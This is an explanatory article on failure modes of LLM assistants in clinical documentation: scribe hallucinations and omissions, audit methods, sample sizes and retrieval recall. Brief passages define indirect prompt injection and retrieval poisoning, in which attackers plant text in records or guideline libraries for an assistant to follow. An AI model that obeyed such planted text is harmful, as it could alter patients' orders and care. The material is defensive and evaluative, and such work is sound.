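# How LLM assistants fail in clinical documentation and decision support, and how to guard against it

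## What clinical assistants read, write and do

Hospitals and clinics use large language models (LLMs) to write visit notes, condense long records, answer clinical questions and, in some places, prepare orders. An LLM is trained on text and produces its answer one piece of text at a time. On its own, it can only turn text into more text. Clinicians work with an assistant, which is an LLM together with the software that feeds it data and acts on its output. The software may supply the recording of a consultation, articles from a medical library, or pages from the electronic health record (EHR), the system that holds a patient's notes, results, medicines and orders. It may also write the result back into that record. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, argues that evaluators should judge the whole sequence of models, data sources,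 tools and human interventions, because the sequence can be unreliable even when the model performs well.

### How an LLM produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers train it on very large amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it gives a high probability to the token that actually came next. In use, the software passes in a sequence of tokens, the prompt. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. For a prompt c, the probability of an answer made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ is a product of these single steps:

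P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Information about the patient enters this product only through c, and everything else comes from training. Developers train the models further by rewarding correct and useful answers, and many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Both methods help, but the models still generate text one token at a time.

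Suppose a doctor records a visit for a cough and never listens to the patient's chest. An assistant drafting the note may still write "lungs clear to auscultation", because notes about coughs very often contain that phrase. This is a hallucination, meaning output that states something its source does not support. It reads as well as the true sentences around it because the same process produced them all. When a human author is unsure, a gap or a clumsy phrase often shows it, but readers of the assistant's draft don't have that clue. Baydili and colleagues note that fluent output may contain unsupported information and offers little insight into where a statement came from or how far to trust it. The opposite fault is an omission, in which the output leaves out clinically relevant information from the source.

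### Retrieval, the record and tool calls

An LLM's training data does not include a patient's potassium result from this morning, and it may include a guideline that has since changed. Developers address this with retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents or the patient's record and gives the results to the LLM before it answers. In a common design, the software splits the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way, finds the few passages whose lists are closest to the question's, and adds them to the prompt.

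The LLM then works from the passages the search returned. If the software takes ten passages and the decisive one ranks eleventh, the LLM will answer without it. The software puts the passages in the same sequence of tokens as the instructions. Developers mark which is which and train models to follow the marks, but this learned behaviour can fail. Prompt injection is input that an LLM treats as an instruction when it should treat it as data. It is indirect when it arrives through a document, a web page or other software. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical LLMs that covers retrieval and tool use, still lists hallucination and grounding (tying an answer to its sources) among the open challenges.

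An assistant needs a format that the EHR accepts to read or write a patient's record. The common standard is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which divides a record into typed units called resources. A laboratory result is an Observation, an allergy is an AllergyIntolerance, a prescription is a MedicationRequest, and a scanned letter is attached to a DocumentReference. Software reads the record by requesting resources, such as every MedicationRequest under one patient's identifier, and writes to it by sending new ones. Each MedicationRequest has a status field, which distinguishes "draft" from "active", and an intent field, which distinguishes a proposal from an order, so changing one word in a field can turn a suggestion into a prescription. Much of the clinically important information is in the free text of letters and notes, which has no such fields.

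To do any of this, the LLM starts with a tool call, a structured request for software to do something, such as search a record or create an order. The developer gives the LLM a list of tools with a description of each and the details it requires. The LLM writes its request as text in the agreed format, naming a tool and filling in the details. The surrounding software reads that text, runs the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the LLM continues from there. Only the software accesses the record, with whatever permissions the hospital has granted, so the hospital can block a request at that point however the LLM words it. Least privilege is the policy of giving an assistant only the data and actions its task needs.

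### Four uses, and how common they are

The most widespread clinical assistant is the AI scribe, which turns a recorded consultation into a draft clinical note. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, describes the usual sequence. The tool records the conversation with consent, an LLM converts the recording into a formatted draft in the EHR, and the clinician reviews, edits and signs it. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses answers from 2,203 hospitals to a national US survey that ran from April to October 2025, in which 73% reported using AI to draft notes from recorded consultations.

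That figure counts hospitals where anyone uses a scribe, and the share of doctors who use one is lower. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 28% of 1,692 US physicians surveyed in January and February 2026 used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes. British estimates vary widely. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of 598 general practitioners (GPs) used a scribe and another 23% had used one before. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 GPs in August 2025, found 14%. Growth in use may explain some of the gap. Recruitment may also contribute, since doctors who use scribes are probably more willing to answer questions about them.

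A record summary condenses information already in the EHR. Of the hospitals Richwine and colleagues studied, 34% used generative AI to produce discharge summaries for patients, 33% to summarise charts for nursing handoff and 26% to summarise charts for a transfer of care.

Clinical question answering works more like a library search, but returns a written answer with references. The best-documented example is OpenEvidence, a platform for US clinicians. Its answers can draw on the full text of the JAMA Network's journals under a content agreement (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). A study published in *JAMA* in October 2026 covered about 950,000 clinicians on the platform. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of about 270 million queries concerned clinical decisions, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale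 Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a commentary, points out that three of the study's authors came from OpenEvidence and that the data cover use but not whether the answers were right. It also notes that questions outside the clinician's own field ranged from 35% of the total in one specialty to 88% in emergency medicine. Wrong answers to such questions are presumably harder for the clinician to recognise.

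The fourth use is the agent, an assistant that works through a task in several steps, chooses each tool call based on the last result, and may change the record as it goes. Adoption figures for agents are missing. None of the sixteen uses in the hospital survey is an agent that prepares or places orders, and the 54% of hospitals that reported using AI for clinical decision support include those using older predictive software.

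Some widely quoted figures on AI use need careful reading. The AMA's 81% is the share of physicians reporting "any awareness or use" of AI; 72% had at least one use in their own practice. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a later survey by the vendor Doximity, which found that more than half of physicians use AI daily. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) put hospital uptake at 31.5% in 2024. The figure for a year later is 77%, but it includes tools separate from the EHR. The closer comparison is probably the 61% of hospitals with generative AI built into the EHR, which is still nearly double the 2024 share.

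### One discharge, step by step

In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman recovering from pneumonia is going home from hospital today. Her kidney function had fallen when she was admitted, so the ward team stopped her ramipril, a blood-pressure medicine that can make such a fall worse. The doctor tells her not to take it again until her GP has repeated the blood test in a week. The hospital's discharge assistant records this conversation, gathers the facts of her stay, drafts the discharge summary and prepares the prescriptions.

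The recording can pick up anyone within earshot, including the patient, a relative or someone behind the next curtain. The doctor may start it late or forget to ask for consent, though the people in the room could notice either lapse. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 63% of the 141 scribe users routinely asked for consent. On a telephone or video visit, the caller may also be posing as the patient. Identity proofing, which confirms that people are who they claim to be before giving them access, guards against this.

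Speech-recognition software then makes the transcript and labels the speakers. No person adds text at this step, but the software can insert words that nobody spoke. For example, it might transcribe "stay off the ramipril" as "stay on the ramipril". Checking the transcript against the audio would catch the error, but few clinicians have time to do this, and nobody can once the vendor deletes the audio.

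Next the assistant searches the record, which contains entries by ward staff, laboratories and clerks, scanned letters from other hospitals, and messages and questionnaires that patients submit through the portal. An attacker could also place text meant for the assistant in an uploaded document. The search returns the medicine list from before the admission, which includes ramipril 5 mg daily, but misses the short ward note explaining why the team stopped it. The doctor who admitted the patient would recognise the old list at once, but a colleague covering weekend discharges might well not realise it is out of date.

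For advice on follow-up, the assistant searches the hospital's guideline library and perhaps the web. The text it finds may have been written by guideline committees, publishers, anyone with editing rights on the intranet or, on the open web, anyone at all. The search may return a version of a guideline that the hospital withdrew last year. It may also return a false or manipulated document that someone put there for an assistant to retrieve, which is called retrieval poisoning. A pharmacist or a chest physician might see that the advice is wrong, but the ward doctor would have to open the reference and check its citation support, which means checking that the cited source exists and says what the sentence citing it claims.

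All of this goes into one prompt, along with standing instructions from the vendor and the hospital, and the LLM writes the draft from it. The misheard transcript matches the old medicine list, so the draft reads "Continue ramipril 5 mg daily". This error is not a hallucination by the definition above, because the sources support it, and a reviewer who compared the draft with the transcript would approve it. The LLM might also have invented a normal chest X-ray or left out the repeat blood test. The doctor who reads the draft is the first person with a fair chance of noticing any of these errors, and the missing blood test is the hardest to notice.

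After finishing the draft, the assistant makes a tool call to create a MedicationRequest for ramipril. Whoever maintains the tools can add text to the LLM's input at this step, through the tool descriptions and results. A call can contain the wrong dose or another patient's identifier, run twice, or create an active order when the hospital wanted a draft. The EHR's fixed checks cover problems such as allergies, interactions and unusual doses, but an ordinary dose of a medicine the patient has taken for years may pass them all. A pharmacist who compares the prescription with the inpatient chart would ask why ramipril has been restarted.

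The clinician's signature is an approval gate, a point at which a person or a fixed rule must accept an action before the software carries it out. The doctor can correct the text here or add a new mistake. At the end of a long shift, a tidy two-page draft is easy to sign unread. If the screen shows the summary while the pending prescription is on another tab, the doctor approves an order without seeing it. After that, the community pharmacist, the GP or the patient, who may remember what the doctor told her, can still catch the error.

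The company that provides the model or the assistant may meanwhile keep the recording, the prompt and the draft. This is called retention, and how long it lasts depends on the contract and the settings. Retention adds no new text, so the risk is that the wrong people read what is stored, whether the provider's staff, a subcontractor or an intruder. Nobody on the ward would notice a leak, so the hospital would have to learn of it from the provider or, if the contract allows one, from an audit.

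### Errors, attacks and harm

The ramipril line was an accident. An attack requires someone who intends the assistant to fail, or to serve a purpose the hospital would refuse. Both can produce the same error. For example, the assistant might retrieve old doses from a forgotten intranet page or from one an attacker planted. Testing on ordinary cases can estimate how often accidents will happen, but it puts no upper limit on how often an attack will succeed. If a hospital checks 500 ordinary summaries and finds errors in ten, it can expect a broadly similar rate in the next 500, as long as the patients and the software stay much the same. An attacker, however, chooses the case, tries again after each failure and keeps whatever worked.

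An error is a fault in the output, whereas harm is an injury or loss to a patient. Baydili and colleagues draw a similar line between technical performance and clinical impact. The expected number of injuries from a fault like the ramipril line is roughly the number of summaries, times the share with the error, times the share of those errors that everyone misses, times the share of missed errors that injure someone. In an invented example, an assistant writes 1,000 summaries a month and 5% contain the error, which makes 50 errors. If reviewers catch 80% of them, they miss ten, and if one in twenty of those injures someone, the hospital should expect one injury every two months. If tired reviewers catch only 60%, the expected injuries double to one a month, even though the assistant's error rate hasn't changed.

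Accurate outputs can also harm patients. This happens when an assistant gives a patient's summary to a caller posing as her, or when a provider leaks a note about her depression. A test that compares outputs with their sources would not detect either problem.

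## Checking notes written from recorded consultations

A hospital can test an AI scribe by comparing its draft notes with what people said in the recorded consultations. Reviewers need the drafts as the software produced them, because a low error rate in signed notes may only mean that doctors heavily corrected the drafts. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a study at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne, collected the transcript, the uncorrected AI note and the final note for each encounter. Reviewers can use these to find the scribe's errors by checking the uncorrected note against the transcript, and then see which errors the doctors removed by checking the final note.

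### Choosing consultations and a reference

Most of the sample should be drawn at random from the clinic's own work, because error rates differ widely between kinds of consultation. The rest should come from situations in which scribes are likely to fail, such as telephone visits, where the doctor can't examine the patient, and visits with noisy rooms, masked speakers or long medicine lists. TechTarget, a trade publication, quotes a clinician who warns that "do" and "don't" sound very similar. One of her patients said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe recorded the patient as a vegetarian.

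Notes from consultations held through an interpreter need a reviewer who speaks both languages. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested whether two AI scribes would copy an interpreter's errors into their notes, using five Spanish–English visits that medical students acted out with 20 deliberate errors. A reviewer who followed only the English would accept a copied error as correct.

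Audio recordings miss information that is shown but not spoken, such as the label on a box of tablets that a patient holds up. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) tested a scribe that used both video and audio to record simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, and only ten of those were omissions. In one of the other errors, it recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

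Staff can also record scripted consultations and run the same recording through several products. A script can include a decision that the doctor withdraws, or two treatments that the doctor offers without choosing between them. Real consultations are longer and messier, so scripted ones can only supplement them.

Reviewers should check the notes against the recording. A transcript may already contain the error, as with "stay on the ramipril" in the discharge example. The doctor's own note is a poor reference too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A test that used such notes as its answer key would count the doctors' errors as the scribe's.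 To use recordings, the hospital needs the patients' consent, and the vendor must keep the audio until the reviewers finish.

### Marking and grading errors

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial scribes on the same consultations. Their paper, *One note in three*, contains the most detailed catalogue of scribe errors, and the examples below come from it.

| Error type | How to recognise it | Example |
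|---|---|---|
| Invented statement | Nothing in the recording supports it | The patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| History written as examination | The note lists a finding from an examination that did not happen | A note of a telephone call had a physical-examination section describing a rash |
| Omission | A relevant fact is in the recording but not the note | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, and the note gave the advice without the diagnosis |
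| Misattribution | The fact belongs to another person or source | A grandmother's breast cancer became the mother's |
| Reversed meaning | A symptom becomes a denial, or the reverse | A patient had inflamed knees, and the note denied any swelling |
| Wrong value or time | A dose, result or date differs | A test result of about 7.7% became 7.0% |
| Plan written as done | A proposal appears as a completed action | A heart tracing that staff had still to arrange appeared as performed |
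| Retracted remark recorded as fact | The speaker withdrew it | The doctor proposed a thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace, and the note had the thumb splint applied |

Published schemes divide errors into omissions, additions, wrong output and misplaced text, but the thumb splint error doesn't fit any of these categories well. The doctor did mention the splint, so the scribe didn't invent it. All eleven findings of this kind came from two products' notes on a single consultation, so it is unknown how often such errors occur.

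Reviewers have to make two passes, one through the note to find unsupported statements and one through the transcript to find omissions. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had two doctors check every sentence of each note for support in the transcript. The doctors also went through the transcript sentence by sentence and marked anything clinically relevant that was missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Reviewers who skip the pass through the transcript tend to miss omissions.

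One rule to settle before checking begins is whether a fact in the wrong section counts as missing. Fox and colleagues treated a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note. In a sample of 40 proposed omissions that their procedure rejected, ten were rejected because the fact appeared in another section. A doctor who looks under "Allergies" and doesn't find a patient's allergy there might still count it as missing.

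Asgari and colleagues classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise. They then combined each major error's likelihood with the severity of its worst plausible consequence, rated on a five-step scale from a brief minor injury or upset to the death of several patients. Fox and colleagues used three grades of severity: critical errors would plausibly change clinical action or safety, supporting errors degrade the record without changing what happens next, and peripheral errors have no plausible consequence. Either scheme works for an audit if reviewers grade each error as if nobody will catch it. The estimate of harm accounts for the chance of catching an error separately, so including it in the grade would count it twice.

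Graders also need written definitions with examples. When two LLMs graded the same details without them, their kappa was 0.18, barely above chance (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). With a written rubric, a different pair of models grading a larger set reached 0.66. Two clinicians who used the rubric matched the grades assigned with it on 25 of 32 findings and were never more than one grade away.

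### One note in three

Fox and colleagues used 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recorded UK primary-care consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated US outpatient encounters, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Scribes B and C received replayed audio. Scribe A received transcripts and produced two notes per consultation in different templates, which brought the total to 565 notes. None of the three had access to patient records.

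An LLM checked every note twelve times, eleven of them for a specific type of error, and proposed 13,678 errors in total. It rated 5,898 of these as important enough to keep. Two LLMs from different developers then read the full note and transcript for each error it kept, with instructions to reject the error if they could reasonably defend the note. This left 618 errors, each upheld either by both models or, when they disagreed, by a third.

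| Product | Notes | Findings | Findings per note | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe A | 282 | 128 | 0.45 | 21.3% |
| Scribe B | 141 | 215 | 1.52 | 40.4% |
| Scribe C | 142 | 275 | 1.94 | 42.3% |
| All | 565 | 618 | 1.09 | 31.3% |

Readers can't use the table to rank the products. Scribe A worked from finished transcripts, so it couldn't make speech recognition errors. Many findings are invented names, sexes and dates, which a scribe connected to the EHR might avoid. Excluding these findings lowers the overall rate to 24.8% and makes a different product the worst. The choice of consultations affects the results even more. The scribes made errors in 43% of notes on the recorded UK consultations, but in only 13.5% of notes on the ten consultations that an author wrote without planning any traps.

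The largest group of findings, 111, concerned allergies and medicines. In one chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but Scribe B's note listed an aspirin allergy. This error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another 93 findings were invented identities. All 53 dropped diagnoses came from Scribe A and occurred with both of its templates, so the cause is probably the product's note format.

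The headline figure also depends heavily on the instructions to the reviewing models. Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 proposed errors, and had the stricter of their two models review them again under a lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. With the same notes and evidence, the share of proposed errors that this model upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 28% to 97%. Even under the strict instruction, the other developer's model on its own flagged 55% of the notes.

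Two clinicians checked samples of the results. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. They also reviewed 13 proposed errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 genuine. Doctors may apply a looser standard than the strict instruction, in which case 31% is too low. Or the two may have tended to agree with whatever the study showed them. The researchers' company, Composo, sells evaluation tools but tested none of its own products here.

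Differences in method also help explain why audits disagree about omissions. In Biro (2025), residents read scripted encounters into two products, and omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Omissions made up only 23% of Fox and colleagues' findings. Reviewers can easily check whether a statement appears in a transcript, but they can disagree about whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The strict reviewers upheld only 6% of proposed omissions, compared with 25% of proposed fabrications. The results are closer when measured as the share of notes with an omission. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated their own AI drafts, and 18% of 356 drafts had an accidental omission. The figure in *One note in three* was 15%.

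NHS England expects hospitals to obtain suppliers' rates of errors and omissions and to keep auditing their own notes, but it doesn't provide a standard for counting them. A buyer who asks a vendor for an error rate should therefore also ask how the vendor counts errors.

### From sentences to notes

Asgari and colleagues had 50 doctors check 12,999 sentences in 450 notes from 18 experiments with GPT-4. The doctors found hallucinations in 191 sentences (1.47%) and graded 44% of these as major. They also judged that 3.45% of the 49,590 transcript sentences were wrongly left out of the notes, and graded 16.7% of these omissions as major. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which sells an AI scribe.

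In this study, a single hallucination was more likely to cause harm than a single omission, but omissions were so much more common that the notes contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. A hospital that checked only for invented statements would miss most of the serious errors in this sample.

A rate of 1.47% per sentence sounds small, but the notes averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence of a 30-sentence note has the same chance of error, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hallucination is

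1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. Real errors are not independent. Bad audio can spoil several statements in one consultation, and a misheard decision may appear in both the history and the plan. The average stays at 0.44 hallucinated sentences per note however the errors fall. If every affected note had three of them, only about 15% of notes would be affected.

Fox and colleagues' results show clustering of this kind, though less than the raw counts suggest. The median note had no findings and the worst had 18. If the 618 findings had fallen at random on the 565 notes, about 67% of notes would have had at least one, but only 31% did. However, several of the twelve passes could report the same error. Fox and colleagues grouped the findings into about 265 distinct errors, which would affect about 37% of notes if scattered at random. An audit should merge duplicates, then report both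 the number of errors per note and the share of notes affected.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) reported errors in far more documents. GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency visits from the doctors' written notes rather than recordings. Only 33% of its summaries were free of errors. Reviewers found hallucinations in 42% and omissions in 47%, and the most common omissions were abnormal examination findings. An emergency physician scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7. The mean score was 0.57, and three errors scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. In the worst case, the summary attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine.

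GPT-4 made that error when it filled a gap where the researchers had removed identifying text. Fifteen of the 48 hallucinations were of this kind, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower than the study's. Newer products also fill gaps, as the invented names in Fox and colleagues' notes show. An audit should include recordings with inaudible words and check whether the scribe marks the gap or makes something up. Williams and Asgari both used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so their rates are a weak guide to products now on sale.

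### How many notes to read

Suppose an error affects a share p of notes. The chance that n randomly chosen notes contain no instance of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one instance of an error that occurs in 1% of notes, reviewers need to read 299 notes. They need to read only 59 if the error occurs in 5% of notes, but 2,995 if it occurs in 0.1%. Conversely, if they read 299 notes and find no instance, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the error affects no more than about 1% of notes.

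This assumes that reviewers recognise every instance. If they notice only half, the hospital needs 598 notes instead of 299. It also assumes that the notes are independent, but notes from one doctor share an accent, a room and a way of speaking. A common rough correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of notes per doctor and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten notes per doctor and a correlation of 0.05, the hospital needs 434 notes instead of 299.

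To check for errors that occur in only one kind of visit, reviewers need a separate sample of notes from those visits. If 1% of telephone notes contain an invented examination, reviewers need to read 299 telephone notes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If one visit in five is by telephone, a random sample of all visits would need about 1,500 notes to include that many telephone notes.

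A sample large enough to find an example of an error may be too small to measure the error rate precisely. In Fox and colleagues' subsample of 115 notes, 27.8% had an error, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.5% to 36.6%. A sample of that size gives a rough estimate of a product's error rate, but it can't reliably distinguish two products whose rates differ by ten percentage points.

### Prompts, links and automated checks

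Changing the instructions to the LLM can greatly reduce errors. Asgari and colleagues told GPT-4 to include important negative findings, list every medicine with its dose and frequency, and mark missing details as unknown. Across 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. Another series of changes cut major omissions from 61 to none. By the formula above, though, finding none in 25 notes is compatible with an error rate of up to 11%, and a prompt tuned on the same few transcripts tends to perform better on them than on new ones.

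A change that looks sensible can also make notes worse. When the researchers had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing the note, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. Hospitals seldom control a commercial scribe's prompt, but they may choose its templates, and the vendor can change the model at any time. Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version number for any of the three products. A hospital should therefore keep a fixed set of recordings, run them through the scribe again after every change it learns of, and require the vendor by contract to announce changes.

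Some AI scribes link each sentence of the draft to the matching part of the recording, so the clinician can check more quickly whether a statement was invented. Someone still has to follow the link and listen, because a passage on the right topic may not support the sentence. These links don't reveal omissions, which have no sentence in the draft to link from. Linking each part of the transcript to the draft would help more with those. Asgari and colleagues' marking software showed reviewers the closest sentence in the note for each part of the transcript, and a scribe could similarly highlight statements in the transcript that have no match in its draft.

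Automated checks have a similar weakness. Fox and colleagues gave LLM judges pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. When the error added or altered content, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the design. When the error left out a fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Results improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A similar step harmed GPT-4's drafts, but here it is used to check a finished note. A version with separate steps caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean ones. A single long prompt caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. If 150 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the separate steps would find 37 of them and raise 23 false alarms, while the single prompt would find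 55 and raise 53. Both would miss most of the notes with omissions. The researchers also had to reset the thresholds for real scribe notes, so a hospital would need to calibrate such a check on its own notes before relying on it.

### The signing clinician

Official guidance relies mainly on the clinician who signs the note to check it. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a review of such guidance, found that documents written for AI scribes agreed most clearly on the need for clinician verification. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

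Omissions may be harder to catch than false statements. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) argues that a reviewer can delete a false statement, but has to notice that a detail is missing and then reconstruct it from memory. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as plain factual errors. Nobody has yet measured how many of the errors in *One note in three* a busy clinician would catch, and clinicians tend to check less once a tool has seemed reliable.

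Clinicians with little time should first check the parts of the note where serious errors are most common. Fox and colleagues recommend checking allergies and medicines, any examination findings, the patient's name and sex where the record doesn't supply them, the diagnosis the doctor gave aloud, and plans that the note records as already done. Signing the note soon after the visit should also help, because the clinician still remembers the consultation.

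Checking takes time that the scribe was meant to save. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to a scribe called Nabla, or to their usual way of working. Over two months, time spent writing each note fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with usual care. The 1.7% fall with DAX could have been due to chance. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla, to 3 minutes 49 seconds, and by 18 seconds without a scribe. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the scribes may have saved more time in the visits where they were used. Scores for burnout and workload also improved somewhat with both products.

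The trial provides less evidence on accuracy, because the researchers surveyed the physicians and did not compare notes with recordings. Physicians said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. According to UCLA Health, the most common were omissions and wrong pronouns. There was one report of a mild adverse event in roughly 15,000 visits with a scribe. That is reassuring about obvious injuries, but an allergy missing from a note might not cause harm until months later, and people might not trace the injury back to the note.

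### Comparison with human notes

Clinicians make errors too, so an AI scribe's error rate is hard to interpret without theirs. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from transcripts, then checked them for errors in the same way as GPT-4's notes. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions. In a vendor's own study, cited by Fox and colleagues, 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same encounters contained hallucinations.

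In the broadest comparison, 30 raters judged notes by 11 AI scribes and 18 people on five standard primary-care cases, without knowing who or what had written them. Human notes scored higher on every aspect of quality, and UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the AI scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. The raters used a modified version of a standard scale for note quality. In an earlier study of emergency notes, two raters using the original scale hardly agreed (a correlation of 0.07). The human notes were probably better, since they scored higher on every aspect, but the scores don't show which notes would have led to more harm.

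Checking notes against audio alone can bias a comparison between doctors' notes and the scribe's. A doctor may write "looks pale" after seeing it but not mentioning it aloud, and a reviewer with only the audio would mark it as invented. For a fair baseline, a hospital can have doctors write notes for some of the test visits on an ordinary working day, before they see the scribe's draft. The same reviewers should then mark both sets without knowing who or what wrote each note, and ask the doctor about any finding the recording doesn't support.

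## Checking answers drawn from a patient's record

Several large health systems are rolling out chatbots that let clinicians ask questions about a patient's record, according to STAT's *How health systems are embracing chatbots to query and summarize patient records* (2026). Reviewers can check a scribe's note against one recording, but an answer from the record may depend on any of a large number of entries. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) used English records in which adults had an average of 1,010 coded events each, not counting letters or notes.

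Suppose a doctor asks whether a 71-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat can start apixaban, which prevents clots but makes bleeding more likely. The assistant may recommend the drug because its search missed a 2019 letter about his bleeding stomach ulcer. It may advise against the drug because a clerk misfiled another patient's letter in his record. Or it may find the ulcer letter and still recommend the drug without working out his risk of bleeding. Better search software would help only with the missed letter, so testers need to find the cause of each wrong answer. To do that, they need a log of the passages the search returned, and the contract should require the vendor to provide it.

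| What the reviewer finds | Cause | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The deciding entry is in the record but not among the passages returned | The search missed it | Better search, or more passages |
| The entry is among the passages, but the answer ignores it | The LLM left it out | A different prompt or model |
| The answer follows the entry, but the entry is false | The record is wrong | Correcting the record, or prompting the LLM to point out conflicts |
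| The passages hold every fact needed, and all are true | The clinical judgement is wrong | A stronger model, or keeping the assistant off this task |

If the cause is still unclear, the reviewer can put the right entries from the record into the prompt by hand and ask again. If the answer is still wrong, at least part of the problem lies outside the search.

### Entries the search misses

Two measures describe a search. Precision is the share of the returned passages that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant passages that the search returned:

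precision = relevant passages returned / all passages returned

recall = relevant passages returned / all relevant passages in the record

Suppose the man's record is divided into 400 passages, eight of which are relevant to his risk of bleeding. The search returns ten passages, six of them relevant, so its precision is 6/10, or 60%, and its recall is 6/8, or 75%. If it returned 40 passages, including all eight relevant ones, recall would rise to 100% but precision would fall to 20%. The 32 irrelevant passages in the LLM's prompt would add cost and delay, and might worsen its answer.

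A recall of 75% is harmless if the two missing passages repeat a normal blood count, but dangerous if one of them is the ulcer letter. Testers should therefore count the facts that reach the answer as well as the passages that reach the prompt. When five notes contain the same fact, retrieving one of them is enough.

In *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) argue that missed information deserves more attention than it gets. As with scribe notes, source links can expose an invented statement but not a missing fact. Checking fully for missing facts requires reading the whole record, which is the work the assistant was meant to spare clinicians. All eight clinicians the lead author had interviewed for an ongoing study raised hallucinations as a concern. None had seriously considered missed information until the interviewer brought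 it up, but all then agreed that it mattered.

The title of Roberts and colleagues' paper is a forecast, and the evidence for it is weaker. They expect LLMs to improve faster than search engines. To show how fragile newer search methods can be, they cite a 2020 competition on COVID-19 literature in which a basic system from the 1960s won the first round. Modern methods were clearly better by the third round, when developers had data for tuning, so the early result may reflect a lack of tuning more than a lack of progress. Roberts and colleagues accept that LLMs able to take in longer prompts will miss less. They know of no large study that measures how often clinical assistants miss information or what harm follows.

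Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports on an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, who evaluated a summary tool from the EHR vendor Epic across a seven-hospital health system. AMIA's *From Flood to Focus* (2026) describes the tool as a way to speed up the review of inpatient charts. The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters and used, on average, 5.8% of the available notes.

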